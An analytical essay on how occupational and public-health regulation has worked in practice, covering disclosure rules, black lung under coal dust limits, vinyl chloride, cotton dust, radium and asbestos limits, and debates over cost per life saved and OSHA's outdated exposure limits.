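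Employers' reactions depended on workers' bargaining power. Employers improved substantially in places with strong unions, whether or not their own workers belonged to one, and did not improve at all where unions were weak. This fits the theory that disclosure works when its audience can penalize the company. Managers probably also reacted to learning from the newspaper that OSHA was handing out large fines, but that alone would not explain the lack of improvement where unions were weak, since managers there could read the same news.

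No statute requires OSHA to issue press releases about its enforcement, so the practice can end when an administration changes. The trade magazine ENR reported that OSHA stopped issuing them after the Obama administration, and quoted a lawyer for employers who thought this was no coincidence. OSHA has since resumed them, and its *News Releases* (2026) include one from August about a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer that faces $496,000 in proposed fines for exposing workers to silica. But the number of inspections limits how many releases OSHA can issue, and *OSHA Safety Inspections on the Decline* (Hounsell, 2026) reports that inspections fell by 20% over six months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024.

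### Mine-safety records in company accounts

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded within months by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, which is mostly about banks. Any company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that owned an American mine had to include the mine's serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in its financial reports. It also had to notify investors within four business days if an inspector issued an imminent danger order.

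All of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration had published inspection results on its website since 2000, usually within a day. But few people visited the site, which ranked 54,506th in the country by traffic in 2015. It also listed results mine by mine, which made it hard for an outsider to put together a company's whole record. The law therefore lets researchers test what happens when public information reaches a larger audience.

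*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies that the law covered with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries by 13%. Minor citations did not rise, which suggests that inspectors were not downgrading serious citations to keep them out of the companies' accounts. Workers at the affected coal mines also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by the equivalent of about 0.9% of revenue.

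One objection is that the 2010 disaster and the public anger after it may have frightened large listed companies more than private ones. Christensen and colleagues responded by looking at 2006, when Congress passed a safety law for all mines after accidents killed 14 workers in the same state. Listed and private owners reacted alike then, and they also followed similar trends from 2000 until the disclosure law. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, although the 2010 disaster killed twice as many people and may have produced a different reaction.

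Investors did seem to notice these reports. A company's shares lost 0.41% on average when it reported an imminent danger order, more than when the same kind of citation appeared only on the regulator's website. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that claimed to invest responsibly. Companies filed these reports on different days, so the shared-date problem in the Inventory studies is much less serious here.

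### The restaurant grades that did not prevent illness

Researchers once cited *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003) above all other studies as proof that disclosure could improve health. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurant windows in January 1998. The paper reported that inspection scores then rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grading. People cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates that later researchers identified.

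Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had meant to build on the Los Angeles result with a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. While designing it, they found that hospital admissions fluctuated too much to detect even a 20% effect, so they re-examined why Los Angeles had been different. Their 2019 paper, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the original estimate from the original years, 1995 to 1999, then extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer series showed that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades appeared. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began.

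The study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, where the outbreak was milder. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other counties in Southern California and found nearly identical apparent benefits from grading, although none of those counties had changed how it graded restaurants.

The statistical model had a separate fault. Its purpose was to compare foodborne illness with other digestive illness, in Los Angeles and elsewhere, before and after the grades. Written in terms of changes, the intended estimate was

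effect = (F_LA − F_CA) − (D_LA − D_CA)

where F is the change in foodborne admissions, D the change in other digestive admissions, and CA the rest of California. The fitted model, however, gave both kinds of illness a single shared trend outside Los Angeles. Suppose foodborne admissions fell by 20% everywhere, while other digestive admissions stayed constant everywhere. The intended formula gives an effect of zero. The fitted model cannot register that foodborne illness also fell on its own elsewhere, so it credits the grades with the full 20%. When Ho and colleagues added the missing term, the effect disappeared.

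In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding of a decline relative to central and northern California but agreed that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. Johnson found effects on neighbours in a different setting, so this is possible, but it cannot explain a decline that began before 1998. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so grades may still improve scores, but there is now no good evidence from Los Angeles that they reduce hospital admissions.

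### Warnings that a number triggers

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, ties disclosure to a calculated risk. A business with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to any chemical the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. It need not warn about a carcinogen if it can show that the exposure, continued over a lifetime, would cause no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people. A product above this threshold may stay on sale with a warning label.

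A business can avoid a lawsuit under the law by changing its product, and some have done so. In 2008 several makers of potato crisps and chips settled a case with California's attorney general by agreeing to reduce acrylamide, a listed carcinogen that forms when starchy food is cooked at high temperatures. This shows that the law can lead to reformulation, but the cause was litigation more than shoppers' reactions to a label. We also can't estimate the change across all products from a few settlements.

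A business can instead attach a warning whether or not the product needs one. A label costs very little, whereas a business that omits it must be able to prove that the exposure is below the threshold, and a private citizen who sues successfully can keep a quarter of the penalty. The law has no comparable penalty for an unnecessary warning. In the model of voluntary disclosure, silence was informative because only the worst firm kept quiet. Here the safest firms have reason to issue the same warning as the most dangerous, and the more of them do so, the less a customer can learn from it. Coffee, which contains acrylamide from roasting, nearly had to carry the warning. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had failed to prove they qualified for an exemption, and the state had to adopt a special regulation the next year to spare them from the requirement.

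### What the successful disclosures had in common

In the cases of drinking water, OSHA's press releases and the mines, the public learned that someone had broken an existing rule. Readers did not have to work out whether a figure was bad, and managers knew what to correct. The Inventory, by contrast, published quantities of chemicals without legal maximums for comparison, and the refineries in Bui's study were cleanest where states had set their own goals. The best evidence for disclosure therefore supports adding it to limits. Bennear and Olmstead made the same point about water, where disclosure complemented existing standards, and left open whether it could replace them.

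The third condition in the section on theory, that someone with leverage must use the information, is too strict as a general rule. The audience's leverage explains the difference between places with strong and weak unions, and probably some of the response to the mine reports. But water suppliers improved although their customers could hardly switch suppliers, and restaurant grades apparently didn't protect diners from illness, although diners could easily avoid restaurants with bad grades.

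Independent inspection matters at least as much. Government inspectors wrote the citations in the OSHA and mine studies, and in both, injuries or serious accidents fell along with the violations. The water studies counted breaches, most of which suppliers had detected themselves, and did not measure illness. The Inventory had the weakest checks, and the improvements reported to it did not always correspond to cleaner air.

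These studies measured common events because rare ones provide too little data for statistical comparison. Between 2000 and 2014, American mines had five accidents that economists classed as disasters based on the number of deaths. If the disclosure rule had applied throughout that period and had cut disasters by 13%, as it did injuries, it would have prevented less than one of them, and no comparison between groups of mines could have detected that effect.

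## Exposure measurements and disease records under numerical limits

The studies in the previous section followed workplaces for a few years, which is too short to study dust diseases. Black lung, for example, rarely shows on an X-ray until a miner has worked underground for at least ten years. The longest record of such a disease under a numerical limit covers American coal miners. The federal government began X-raying them in 1970, just after Congress limited the dust in their air.

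### The coal dust limit of 1969

Coal mine dust causes black lung, or coal workers' pneumoconiosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. In its most severe form, progressive massive fibrosis, the scars are masses more than a centimetre wide, and American law presumes that a miner who has it is totally disabled.

American officials had recommended limits on coal dust since the 1930s, but these did little to protect miners. *Nuisance Dust* (Derickson, 2013) traces the limits to the US Public Health Service, which regarded the dust as a mere nuisance. Some federal officials disagreed but could not change the recommendation. The Service later collected evidence against its own view. In its survey of the Appalachian coalfields, published in 1968, 9% of working miners and 18% of non-working miners had signs of the disease on their X-rays.

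In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. It drew attention to the dangers of mining, and early the next year West Virginia miners went on strike over black lung. *A Scourge Returns* credits the strike with bringing about the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969. The Act limited respirable dust to 3 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and to 2 milligrams three years later. It also required four inspections a year of every underground mine, and gave miners with early signs of disease the right to move to a less dusty job.

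### Fifty years of X-rays

The Act created the X-ray survey that was later used to measure its results. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, offers every working coal miner a free X-ray on hiring, another three years later and then one about every five years. At least two certified readers must agree on each result. The table below shows the share of underground miners with 25 or more years of service who had black lung. The 1999 regional low and the latest figure come from WVTF's *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (2026). The other figures, which run to 2017, come from *Continued Increase in Prevalence of Coal Workers' Pneumoconiosis in the United States* (Blackley, Halldin and Laney, 2018). Central Appalachia here means Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia.

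| Period | United States | Central Appalachia |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | over 30% | – |
| Late 1990s | about 5% | 7% |
| Five years to 2017 | over 10% | 20.6% |
| Five years to 2026 | – | 32.5% |

Massive fibrosis followed the same pattern. Nationally, it fell from about 3.5% of these miners to 0.5% by the late 1990s, but by 2017 it affected 4.5% of those in central Appalachia.

The X-rays show the effects of past dust exposure. A miner with 25 years' service in 1975 had started by 1950 and spent most of his career without a federal limit. By the late 1990s, many miners with the same service had worked almost entirely under the Act. The fall in disease between those dates is good evidence that the Act prevented disease, although the inspections and job transfers may have contributed. By 2017, nearly everyone with 25 years' service had spent a whole career under the 2-milligram limit, and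 the disease had doubled.

The survey's main weakness is that miners can decline the X-ray, and in recent decades only 30% to 40% have taken part. Even the mandatory first X-ray is often missing. Hall, Reynolds and colleagues (2023), in *Submission of mandatory respiratory health examinations among US coal miners*, found that only 43.9% of participants who had started work since 1971 had received it.

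Laney and Attfield, in *Examination of Potential Sources of Bias*, tested whether participation could have produced the trend. Among miners with 20 or more years of service, the disease rate fell from 29.8% in the early 1970s to about 3% in the late 1990s, then rose to 6.5% in 2005–09. Mining had moved west, where the coal is less harmful, but this would have lowered the national rate by only about one percentage point. NIOSH had also begun sending a mobile X-ray unit to places with many cases, which could have caused a false rise, but the unit found less disease than the regular programme did (11.4% compared with 25.0% in southern Appalachia). Miners who had learned they were ill were about a fifth less likely to return for their next X-ray, so the survey probably understated the disease in most years.

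Two other sources suggest that the true rates are higher. Halldin, Wolfe and Laney (2015), in *Comparative Respiratory Morbidity of Former and Current US Coal Miners*, found the disease 1.5 times as often in former miners as in current miners. The survey does not routinely cover former miners. The autopsies after the Upper Big Branch explosion of 2010 did not rely on volunteers. Pathologists had enough lung tissue to examine 24 of the 29 dead, and Monforton (2011) reported that 71% of those 24 had black lung. Pathologists can find milder disease than X-rays show, so this figure is not directly comparable with those in the table.

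The latest figure for central Appalachia comes from only 280 miners, 91 of whom had the disease. If they were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 27% and 38%, well above the 2017 figure of 20.6%. The miners volunteered, so the sample was not random, but Laney and Attfield's tests give little reason to think that volunteering alone could produce such a large rise.

### Operators who took their own samples

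The dust measurements are much less reliable than the X-rays, because the Act made mine operators monitor their own compliance. Operators took 97.2% of the 314,118 samples that researchers compiled from 36 underground mines for 1970 to 1987. *The Fox Guarding the Chicken Coop* (Weeks, 2003), a history of corruption in the programme, takes its title from miners' description of this arrangement.

The standard sampler was a pump that drew air through a filter, which a laboratory later weighed. Anyone who wanted a low reading could hang the pump in clean air, switch it off early or take the sample on a slow day. In 1991 Peabody, then the country's largest coal company, pleaded guilty to tampering with samples and paid a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors won convictions against other companies and individuals during the 1990s.

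The government lost its largest case. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had noticed dust filters with a clean white patch in the middle, as if someone had blown air back through them to remove the dust. In April 1991 it issued about 4,700 citations to more than 800 mines. The operators replied that knocking the filter case or stepping on the hose could leave the same mark. An administrative judge ruled that MSHA had not proved deliberate tampering, and its appeals failed. The convictions in other cases prove fraud at a number of mines, but nobody knows what share of all samples was false.

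Even when samples were honest, a mine could comply if a miner breathed more than twice the limit on one shift, because MSHA averaged the readings from several shifts. MSHA tried to base citations on single shifts, but a federal appeals court blocked the policy in September 1998, as MSHA recounted when it later proposed the policy again.

The disease record is a useful check on operators' dust readings because operators do not read the X-rays. If every low dust reading had been false, black lung would not have fallen by five-sixths. But no one could have predicted from operators' readings that the disease was about to return, since most of the readings met the limit.

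### Why black lung returned

Fraud is one of several explanations for the return, and the way the limit was measured may be another. The law limited total dust and adjusted that limit for quartz, the main form of silica in mines. If a sample contained more than 5% quartz, the limit became 10 milligrams divided by the percentage. At 10% quartz the limit was 1 milligram of dust, and at 20% it was half a milligram. In both cases the limit allowed 0.1 milligrams (100 micrograms) of quartz, twice what OSHA now allows at a stone workshop.

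The formula could protect miners only if the laboratory's quartz percentage matched the rock they were cutting. If a mine's last sample contained 5% quartz, its limit is 2 milligrams. If the crew then cuts into sandstone and the quartz rises to 15%, air with 1.8 milligrams of dust contains 270 micrograms of quartz, but the mine appears to comply until somebody takes a new sample. This mismatch became more likely as Appalachian companies exhausted thick seams and turned to thin ones, where machines must cut more of the surrounding rock.

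Shifts also grew longer, but samples under the old rule covered at most eight hours, so any dust inhaled after that went unrecorded. A miner who worked ten hours at 2 milligrams inhaled 25% more dust than the rule assumed. Laney and Attfield add that small mines, which are common in the region, often lack the knowledge and money to control dust well.

*Assessment of pneumoconiosis by dusty job type among underground coal miners* (Myers, Blackley and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on who falls ill. It covers 30,319 underground miners whom NIOSH X-rayed between 1991 and 2024. After adjusting for years of service, miners who had run continuous mining machines, which cut the coal, were three times as likely to have massive fibrosis as those who never had. Roof bolters, who drill into the rock overhead, were 1.4 times as likely. This supports the silica explanation, since both jobs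 release dust from rock. Region made a larger difference. Central Appalachian miners had ten times the rate of massive fibrosis found elsewhere, after the same adjustment. Even workers who tended conveyor belts there had more black lung (6.4%) than machine operators elsewhere (2.3%).

This pattern fits silica, but it would also fit poor ventilation or false samples, if these were more common in the region. Examining miners' lungs is a better test. *Continued increase in prevalence of r-type opacities among underground coal miners* (Hall, Blackley and colleagues, 2019) found that a type of X-ray shadow associated with silicosis, the disease that silica causes, was becoming more common. Pathologists have also found more silica particles in lungs with silica-type massive fibrosis. But Laney and Attfield noted in 2014 that only a minority of the new cases showed silica nodules. Most likely, silica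 explains much of the severe disease, while long hours and too much dust of every kind explain many of the milder cases.

Britain's National Coal Board compared measured dust exposures with more than 30,000 X-rays and found that no single component of the dust was responsible for the disease. According to *A short history of the toxicology of inhaled particles*, total respirable dust predicted it best, and unions, employers and government agreed on a limit of 7 milligrams on that basis. The research was sound for the mines it covered, but a crew that cuts sandstone to reach a thin seam breathes a different mixture, so the evidence for a limit on total dust does not automatically apply there.

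Differences between countries also show that a numerical limit alone does not determine disease rates. Two Australian states had little black lung for more than 20 years under a looser limit than the American one, but the disease has since re-emerged in Australia too.

### The dust rules of 2014 and 2024

NIOSH recommended halving the coal dust limit to 1 milligram per cubic meter of air in 1995. MSHA's 2014 rule lowered it to 1.5, starting in August 2016. The rule also required samples to cover the whole shift, however long, and allowed inspectors to cite a mine for a single excessive reading.

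Operators also had to use continuous personal monitors for miners in the dustiest jobs. The monitor weighs dust as it collects and displays the concentration during the shift, so the crew can fix the ventilation if the reading climbs instead of waiting for laboratory results. It also stores its readings, which makes them harder to alter, but someone can still get a falsely low reading by keeping it in clean air. The monitor cannot distinguish silica from coal, so a silica limit still requires filter samples and laboratory analysis.

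Sampling fraud remained a concern after the new rule. In July 2018 federal prosecutors charged eight employees of two Kentucky mines with falsifying dust results, according to WFPL's *Central Appalachia's Black Lung Rates Highest In 25 Years*.

It is too early to judge the 2014 rule by its effect on disease. The National Mining Association, an industry group, told WVTF that today's cases come from exposures years or decades ago and do not reflect present conditions. The association is right about timing, but those exposures also occurred under a legal limit. The industry's claim of 97% compliance with silica limits in 2025 is not very reassuring. WVTF's reporting partners found more than 5,000 readings in government data since 2014 that showed miners breathing excessive silica.

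Coal miners got a separate silica limit only in 2024. The government's health experts had recommended 50 micrograms as early as 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After decades of delays and broken promises, coal miners hail rule* (2023). MSHA's *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica and Improving Respiratory Protection* (2024) adopted that figure for all mines. Coal operators had until April 14, 2025 to comply, and other mines until April 8, 2026. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a critical report from advocacy groups, gives the projected cost to the coal industry as $8.2 million a year.

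The limit has never taken effect. Mining companies sued, and a federal appeals court suspended the rule in April 2025. WKMS's *High rates of black lung disease have coal miner advocates demanding action* (2026) reports that MSHA did not contest the suspension and asked the court to extend it. In November 2025 the agency told the court that it would reconsider parts of the rule, and in April 2026 it indefinitely delayed the changes for other mines. Coal miners remain under the old formula, which allows roughly 100 micrograms.

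On November 12, 2026, MSHA published a replacement proposal, with comments open until January 11. It keeps the 50-microgram limit but changes how MSHA would enforce it. Grist's *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes 'deregulatory' protections* reports that operators would sample "as frequently as necessary", by their own judgement, instead of on a fixed schedule. WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026) reports that only inspectors' samples could lead to a fine, and only if they exceeded the limit by 21%. A mine could therefore reach about 60 micrograms without being fined.

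How much protection is lost depends on how often inspectors sample. Suppose a mine exceeds the fining level on one shift in ten, and an inspector samples one shift at each of the year's four inspections. The chance of catching at least one excessive shift in a year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Because operators could not be fined for their own samples, the change would give them less reason to falsify those samples, but also less reason to lower the dust after a bad reading.

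MSHA expects the proposal to save mining companies $28.7 million a year, including $2.43 million for coal companies. Emily Sarver, a mining expert at Virginia Tech, told Grist that she would rather see the proposal proceed than wait years for something better, because the old limit does not protect miners enough. She also thought the 2024 rule would be hard to enforce because it relied on many laboratories. Miners' advocates replied that the new margins and sampling rules would nullify the limit. Both positions are reasonable. Even a weakened limit of 60 would improve on 100 if mines obeyed it, but the history of coal dust gives little reason to expect them to obey it without checks.

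### Vinyl chloride and cotton dust

Some limits have worked much better. Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, causes angiosarcoma of the liver, an extremely rare cancer. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich announced that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of it. In *Deceit and Denial* (2002), the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner recount how manufacturers already knew about an Italian experiment in which the gas gave rats the same cancer, and had kept quiet about it.

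Until April 1974, OSHA allowed 500 parts per million of vinyl chloride in workplace air. It cut the limit to 50 that month and to 1 in October, averaged over eight hours. Manufacturers said they could not reach 1 part per million, and an industry study predicted the loss of up to two million jobs. Yet plants complied within a few years, mostly by sealing leaks, opening the reactors less often and stripping leftover gas from the plastic. They could also reuse the recovered gas as raw material. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress, compared predicted and actual costs in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). The forecast for OSHA was about $1 billion, but a later study estimated actual spending at $228 million to $278 million.

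The health record is unusually clear because angiosarcoma is so rare that a few cases at one factory are hard to attribute to anything but workplace exposure. The great majority of known cases are among people who started work before the limit took effect. Because the cancer usually takes more than 20 years to appear, this pattern was weak evidence in 1985, but after half a century it is strong evidence that the limit works.

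Cotton dust was a harder problem because it affected far more workplaces. It causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which begins with a tight chest on the first day back at work and can end in permanent disability. In 1978 OSHA limited the dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre in yarn making and 750 in weaving. OSHA estimates that about 40,000 workers, or 20% of the workforce, had the disease that year. By 1983, according to OSHA, the rate had fallen to about 1%.

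Preventing new cases cannot explain all of such a steep fall. Early symptoms often disappear when the air improves, and the later rate would not include workers who had already left the mills with damaged lungs. The recovery of those who stayed is still an effect of cleaner air, so brown lung is a quicker test of a limit than black lung.

Compliance again cost much less than expected. The Office of Technology Assessment gave OSHA's forecast as about $280 million a year and the actual cost as about $83 million, both in 1982 dollars. Mills had been replacing old machines with faster ones that also released less dust, so the cost of the rule is hard to separate from the cost of modernisation, and some of the improvement in air quality came from modernisation. Later evidence on cost forecasts is more mixed, but in these two industries the remedy was already available or nearly so. Central Appalachian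 mines have no comparable machine for reaching a thin seam without cutting rock.

### Radium and asbestos

A limit that everyone obeys can still fail if the research behind it is wrong. The limits for radium and asbestos were both based on studies of small groups of workers, but had very different results.

In the 1910s and 1920s, American factories employed young women to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint. They shaped their brushes with their lips and swallowed a little paint each time. The body treats radium much like calcium and stores it in bone, where its radiation destroyed jaws and caused cancers. Several women sued and won a settlement in 1928, after heavy newspaper coverage. There was still no legal or recommended limit on radium exposure when wartime orders for instrument dials began to grow.

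In 1941 a committee of the National Bureau of Standards set a maximum of 0.1 micrograms of radium in a worker's body. Its evidence came largely from the physicist Robley Evans, who had measured 27 exposed people. The 20 with injuries had at least 1.2 micrograms, and the seven without had no more than 0.5. The limit was a twelfth of the lowest amount measured in an injured person and a fifth of the highest measured in an uninjured person.

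Later research supported the choice, even though 27 people is a very small sample. In *Radium in Humans* (1994), R. E. Rowland reviewed 2,383 people with measured radium levels. All 64 bone cancers of the main type occurred among the 264 people whose skeletons had absorbed more than 10 grays of radiation.

The British asbestos limit was based on a larger group of workers but did worse. In 1968 a committee of the British Occupational Hygiene Society recommended a limit of 2 fibres of white asbestos per millilitre of air. It relied on data from 290 employees of a Rochdale textile factory owned by Turner & Newall, the country's largest asbestos company. All had worked there for at least ten years, and only eight showed early signs of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The committee estimated that a worker exposed at the limit for 50 years would have about a 1% chance of developing these signs.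 The factory inspectorate used the 2-fibre limit to enforce new regulations from 1970.

The group excluded workers who had already quit, including any who quit because they were ill. Many of the remaining workers had not been there long enough for the disease to appear. The company's own medical staff had judged who was ill, and nobody had measured the dust that each worker breathed in earlier years. The committee also based its limit on asbestosis, though doctors already knew that asbestos caused cancer.

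Further study of the same factory undermined the estimate. Berry, Gilson and colleagues found in 1979 that keeping possible asbestosis to 1% of men after 40 years might require a limit between 0.3 and 1.1 fibres. A year earlier, the epidemiologist Julian Peto had calculated that up to one man in ten might die of an asbestos disease after a working life at the legal limit.

These limits differed in more important ways than sample size. Evans could measure the radium still in each person's body and had sought out people who were ill, and the radium committee allowed a wide margin for what it did not know. The asbestos committee had to guess at past exposure, relied on a Rochdale group that over-represented workers well enough to stay, and set its limit at the level its estimate seemed to permit. Britain cut the limit for white asbestos to 1 fibre in 1983 and half a fibre in 1984. For more than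 a decade before that, a factory could comply with the official limit while exposing its workers to several times the dose that the later evidence supported.

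## Court, rulemaking and cost records on limits that overreach or go out of date

The British asbestos limit was too lax, but critics of American regulation have more often complained of limits so strict that the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere. In the 1980s an economist tried to measure how often this happened. His figures became famous, but they depend heavily on how he treated deaths decades in the future.

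### The price of a life saved

Morrall (1986), in *A Review of the Record*, compared 44 federal rules that aimed to prevent deaths. He worked at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews new regulations. He estimated each rule's cost per life saved, mostly from forecasts agencies made when deciding whether to adopt it. The estimates in his full table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, range from $100,000 to $72 billion, and seven of its entries appear below.

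| Rule | Status in 1986 | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved (millions of 1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns in cars | In force | 1,300 | 0.1 |
| Servicing of truck wheel rims | In force | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Workplace asbestos (1972) | In force | 396 | 7.4 |
| Workplace arsenic | In force | 11.7 | 92.5 |
| Ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed | In force | 68 | 132 |
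| Benzene from maleic anhydride plants | Rejected | 0.029 | 820 |
| Workplace formaldehyde | Proposed | 0.01 | 72,000 |

The median cost per life saved was $500,000 for rules against accidents and $37.6 million for rules against cancer. Morrall calculated that $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through OSHA's safety rules but only 27 through its cancer rules. He attributed the gap largely to the statutes, because safety laws generally call for rules that are "reasonable" or "practicable", whereas some health laws call for absolute or nearly absolute protection. He also looked at 16 studies of what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death, which implied values between $400,000 and $9.7 million per life. By that measure, about half of the 26 rules in force were worth their cost.

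Twelve years later, in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that many of the table's costliest rules had never taken effect. Of the 13 rules that cost more than $100 million per life, agencies had already rejected eight, four were still proposals, and only the DES ban was in force. When an agency drops a rule because it costs too much, the system has worked, yet people who cited the table counted these rules among the system's worst failures. Her criticism slightly overstates the agencies' restraint, because OSHA did issue a formaldehyde limit in December 1987.

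Her main objection was to discounting. Morrall discounted future lives at 10% a year, so a life saved *t* years from now counted as 1/1.1ᵗ of a life. This hardly affects a steering column, which can save a driver on the day he buys the car, but a limit on arsenic prevents cancers that would have appeared decades later. Heinzerling found that discounting had cut the arsenic limit's benefit from 11.7 lives a year to about 0.35, which corresponds to a delay of about 37 years. At $92.5 million per discounted life, the limit costs about $32 million a year. That is $2.8 million per life without discounting, or about $8 million at a discount rate of 3%.

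Morrall had anticipated this objection. If an agency discounts costs but not lives, a rule that saves 100 people in ten years looks better than an equally expensive one that saves 99 people now, and a rule with permanent benefits would be worth any immediate cost. Donohue (1999), in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, also disagreed with Heinzerling on this point. These arguments justify some discounting but not a rate of 10%, and the choice of rate alone decides whether the arsenic limit looks reasonable or absurd.

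Heinzerling also objected that Morrall had replaced some agencies' estimates of risk with lower ones. She found that with the agencies' own estimates and no discounting, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life saved. Morrall had also lowered some estimates for safety rules. For instance, he assumed that one rule would prevent half of the relevant accidents, while the agency had assumed it would prevent all of them. In *Saving Lives*, Morrall (2003) replied that most of the specific criticism rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He extended the comparison to 76 regulatory actions and again found cancer rules less cost-effective than safety rules.

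Heinzerling's critique removes most of the evidence that the limits in force were absurdly expensive, but their costs per life saved still differ widely. Even at $2.8 million per life, the arsenic limit costs 28 times as much as the steering column rule. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether anyone could have spent the money on car safety instead. OSHA cannot make a copper smelter pay for safer cars, so relaxing the arsenic limit would not have saved any drivers.

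The costs in the table were forecasts, and forecasts of this kind are often too high. The Office of Technology Assessment checked eight standards and found that, for a good number of them, industry had spent considerably less than OSHA predicted, as it did on cotton dust. OSHA has to persuade a court that firms can comply, so it usually assumes that they will use familiar equipment such as fans and enclosures. Some firms then find a cheaper method. But low spending can also mean that firms did not fully comply, and the office found a few cases in which OSHA had misjudged what was feasible. If a limit costs a quarter of the forecast, as the one on vinyl chloride did, its cost per life saved is also a quarter of the forecast, if it saves as many lives as expected.

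### The benzene decision

Morrall blamed the health statutes for expensive limits, but the US Supreme Court had already restricted how OSHA could use its statute. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of leukaemia among workers exposed to much higher levels but little evidence about the risk at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest limit industry could achieve.

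The Court rejected the new limit in July 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion for four of the nine justices. He reasoned that Congress had told OSHA to make workplaces safe, not free of risk. Before OSHA can tighten a limit, it must therefore show that the existing exposure poses a **significant risk** and that the new limit would reduce it. It may then set the limit as low as is feasible. Justice William Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote against the limit, instead thought that Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice between lives and costs to the agency.

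Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not qualify, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal. He left OSHA to draw the line between them, and it has since treated one death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as significant. The test determines when OSHA may set a limit. It is not a risk threshold for employers, who have to comply only with the limit on a substance's concentration in the air.

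The four dissenters, led by Justice Thurgood Marshall, argued that workers would now bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. Later events support their argument. OSHA spent years estimating the risk before it again adopted a limit of 1 part per million in September 1987. In Morrall's table, the risk of death under the old limit is 8.8 in 10,000 a year, or about 4% over 45 years, which is roughly forty times the level in Stevens's example. The table also lists an estimated 3.8 lives saved a year by the new limit. By that estimate, the delay of more than nine years will have led to about 35 deaths, although some plants had already reduced their benzene levels.

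The reply to the dissent is that without such a test, an agency can spend its time on trivial risks. Morrall mentioned that a proposed ban on the cosmetic dye Orange No. 17 would have saved one life in 2,000 years. Requiring a risk estimate would have prevented that proposal at little expense. The requirement does much more harm when a real danger is hard to quantify, and when an agency has hundreds of substances to deal with.

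### Limits from 1968

When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing industry and federal standards without hearings. OSHA used this power to set limits for about 400 substances. Most of these limits came from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. The association kept revising its list almost every year, but after the two years, OSHA could change a limit only through a full rulemaking.

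Between June 1972 and September 1992, OSHA wrote individual exposure limits for only 12 substances, including asbestos, lead and benzene, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's list of its standards. In January 1989 the agency tried to catch up with a single rule that lowered the limits for 212 substances and set limits for 164 that had none. Revising the 212 limits individually at that pace would have taken about 350 years. OSHA predicted that the rule would prevent about 700 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year, at an annual cost of $788 million. That is about $1.1 million per death prevented, without counting the illnesses or discounting future lives saved, which looks cheap compared with most of the cancer rules in Morrall's table.

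Industry groups sued because they thought OSHA lacked evidence for some limits, and unions sued because they thought others were too weak. In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*. OSHA had discussed many of the substances in groups, by type of harm, but the court held that the benzene test applied to each substance separately. OSHA had to show how much risk workers faced at the old limit, how far the new limit would reduce it, and that each affected industry could comply. The agency could not do this for hundreds of chemicals at once, so in 1993 it went back to enforcing the old limits. Some states that run their own safety programmes kept the 1989 figures.

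Most of OSHA's limits still date from about 1970, and the agency describes many as outdated and inadequate. For toluene, a common solvent, the federal limit is 200 parts per million. The 1989 rule would have halved it, and the hygienists now recommend 20. OSHA has tightened only a few limits since the ruling, including those for hexavalent chromium in 2006, silica in 2016 and beryllium in 2017.

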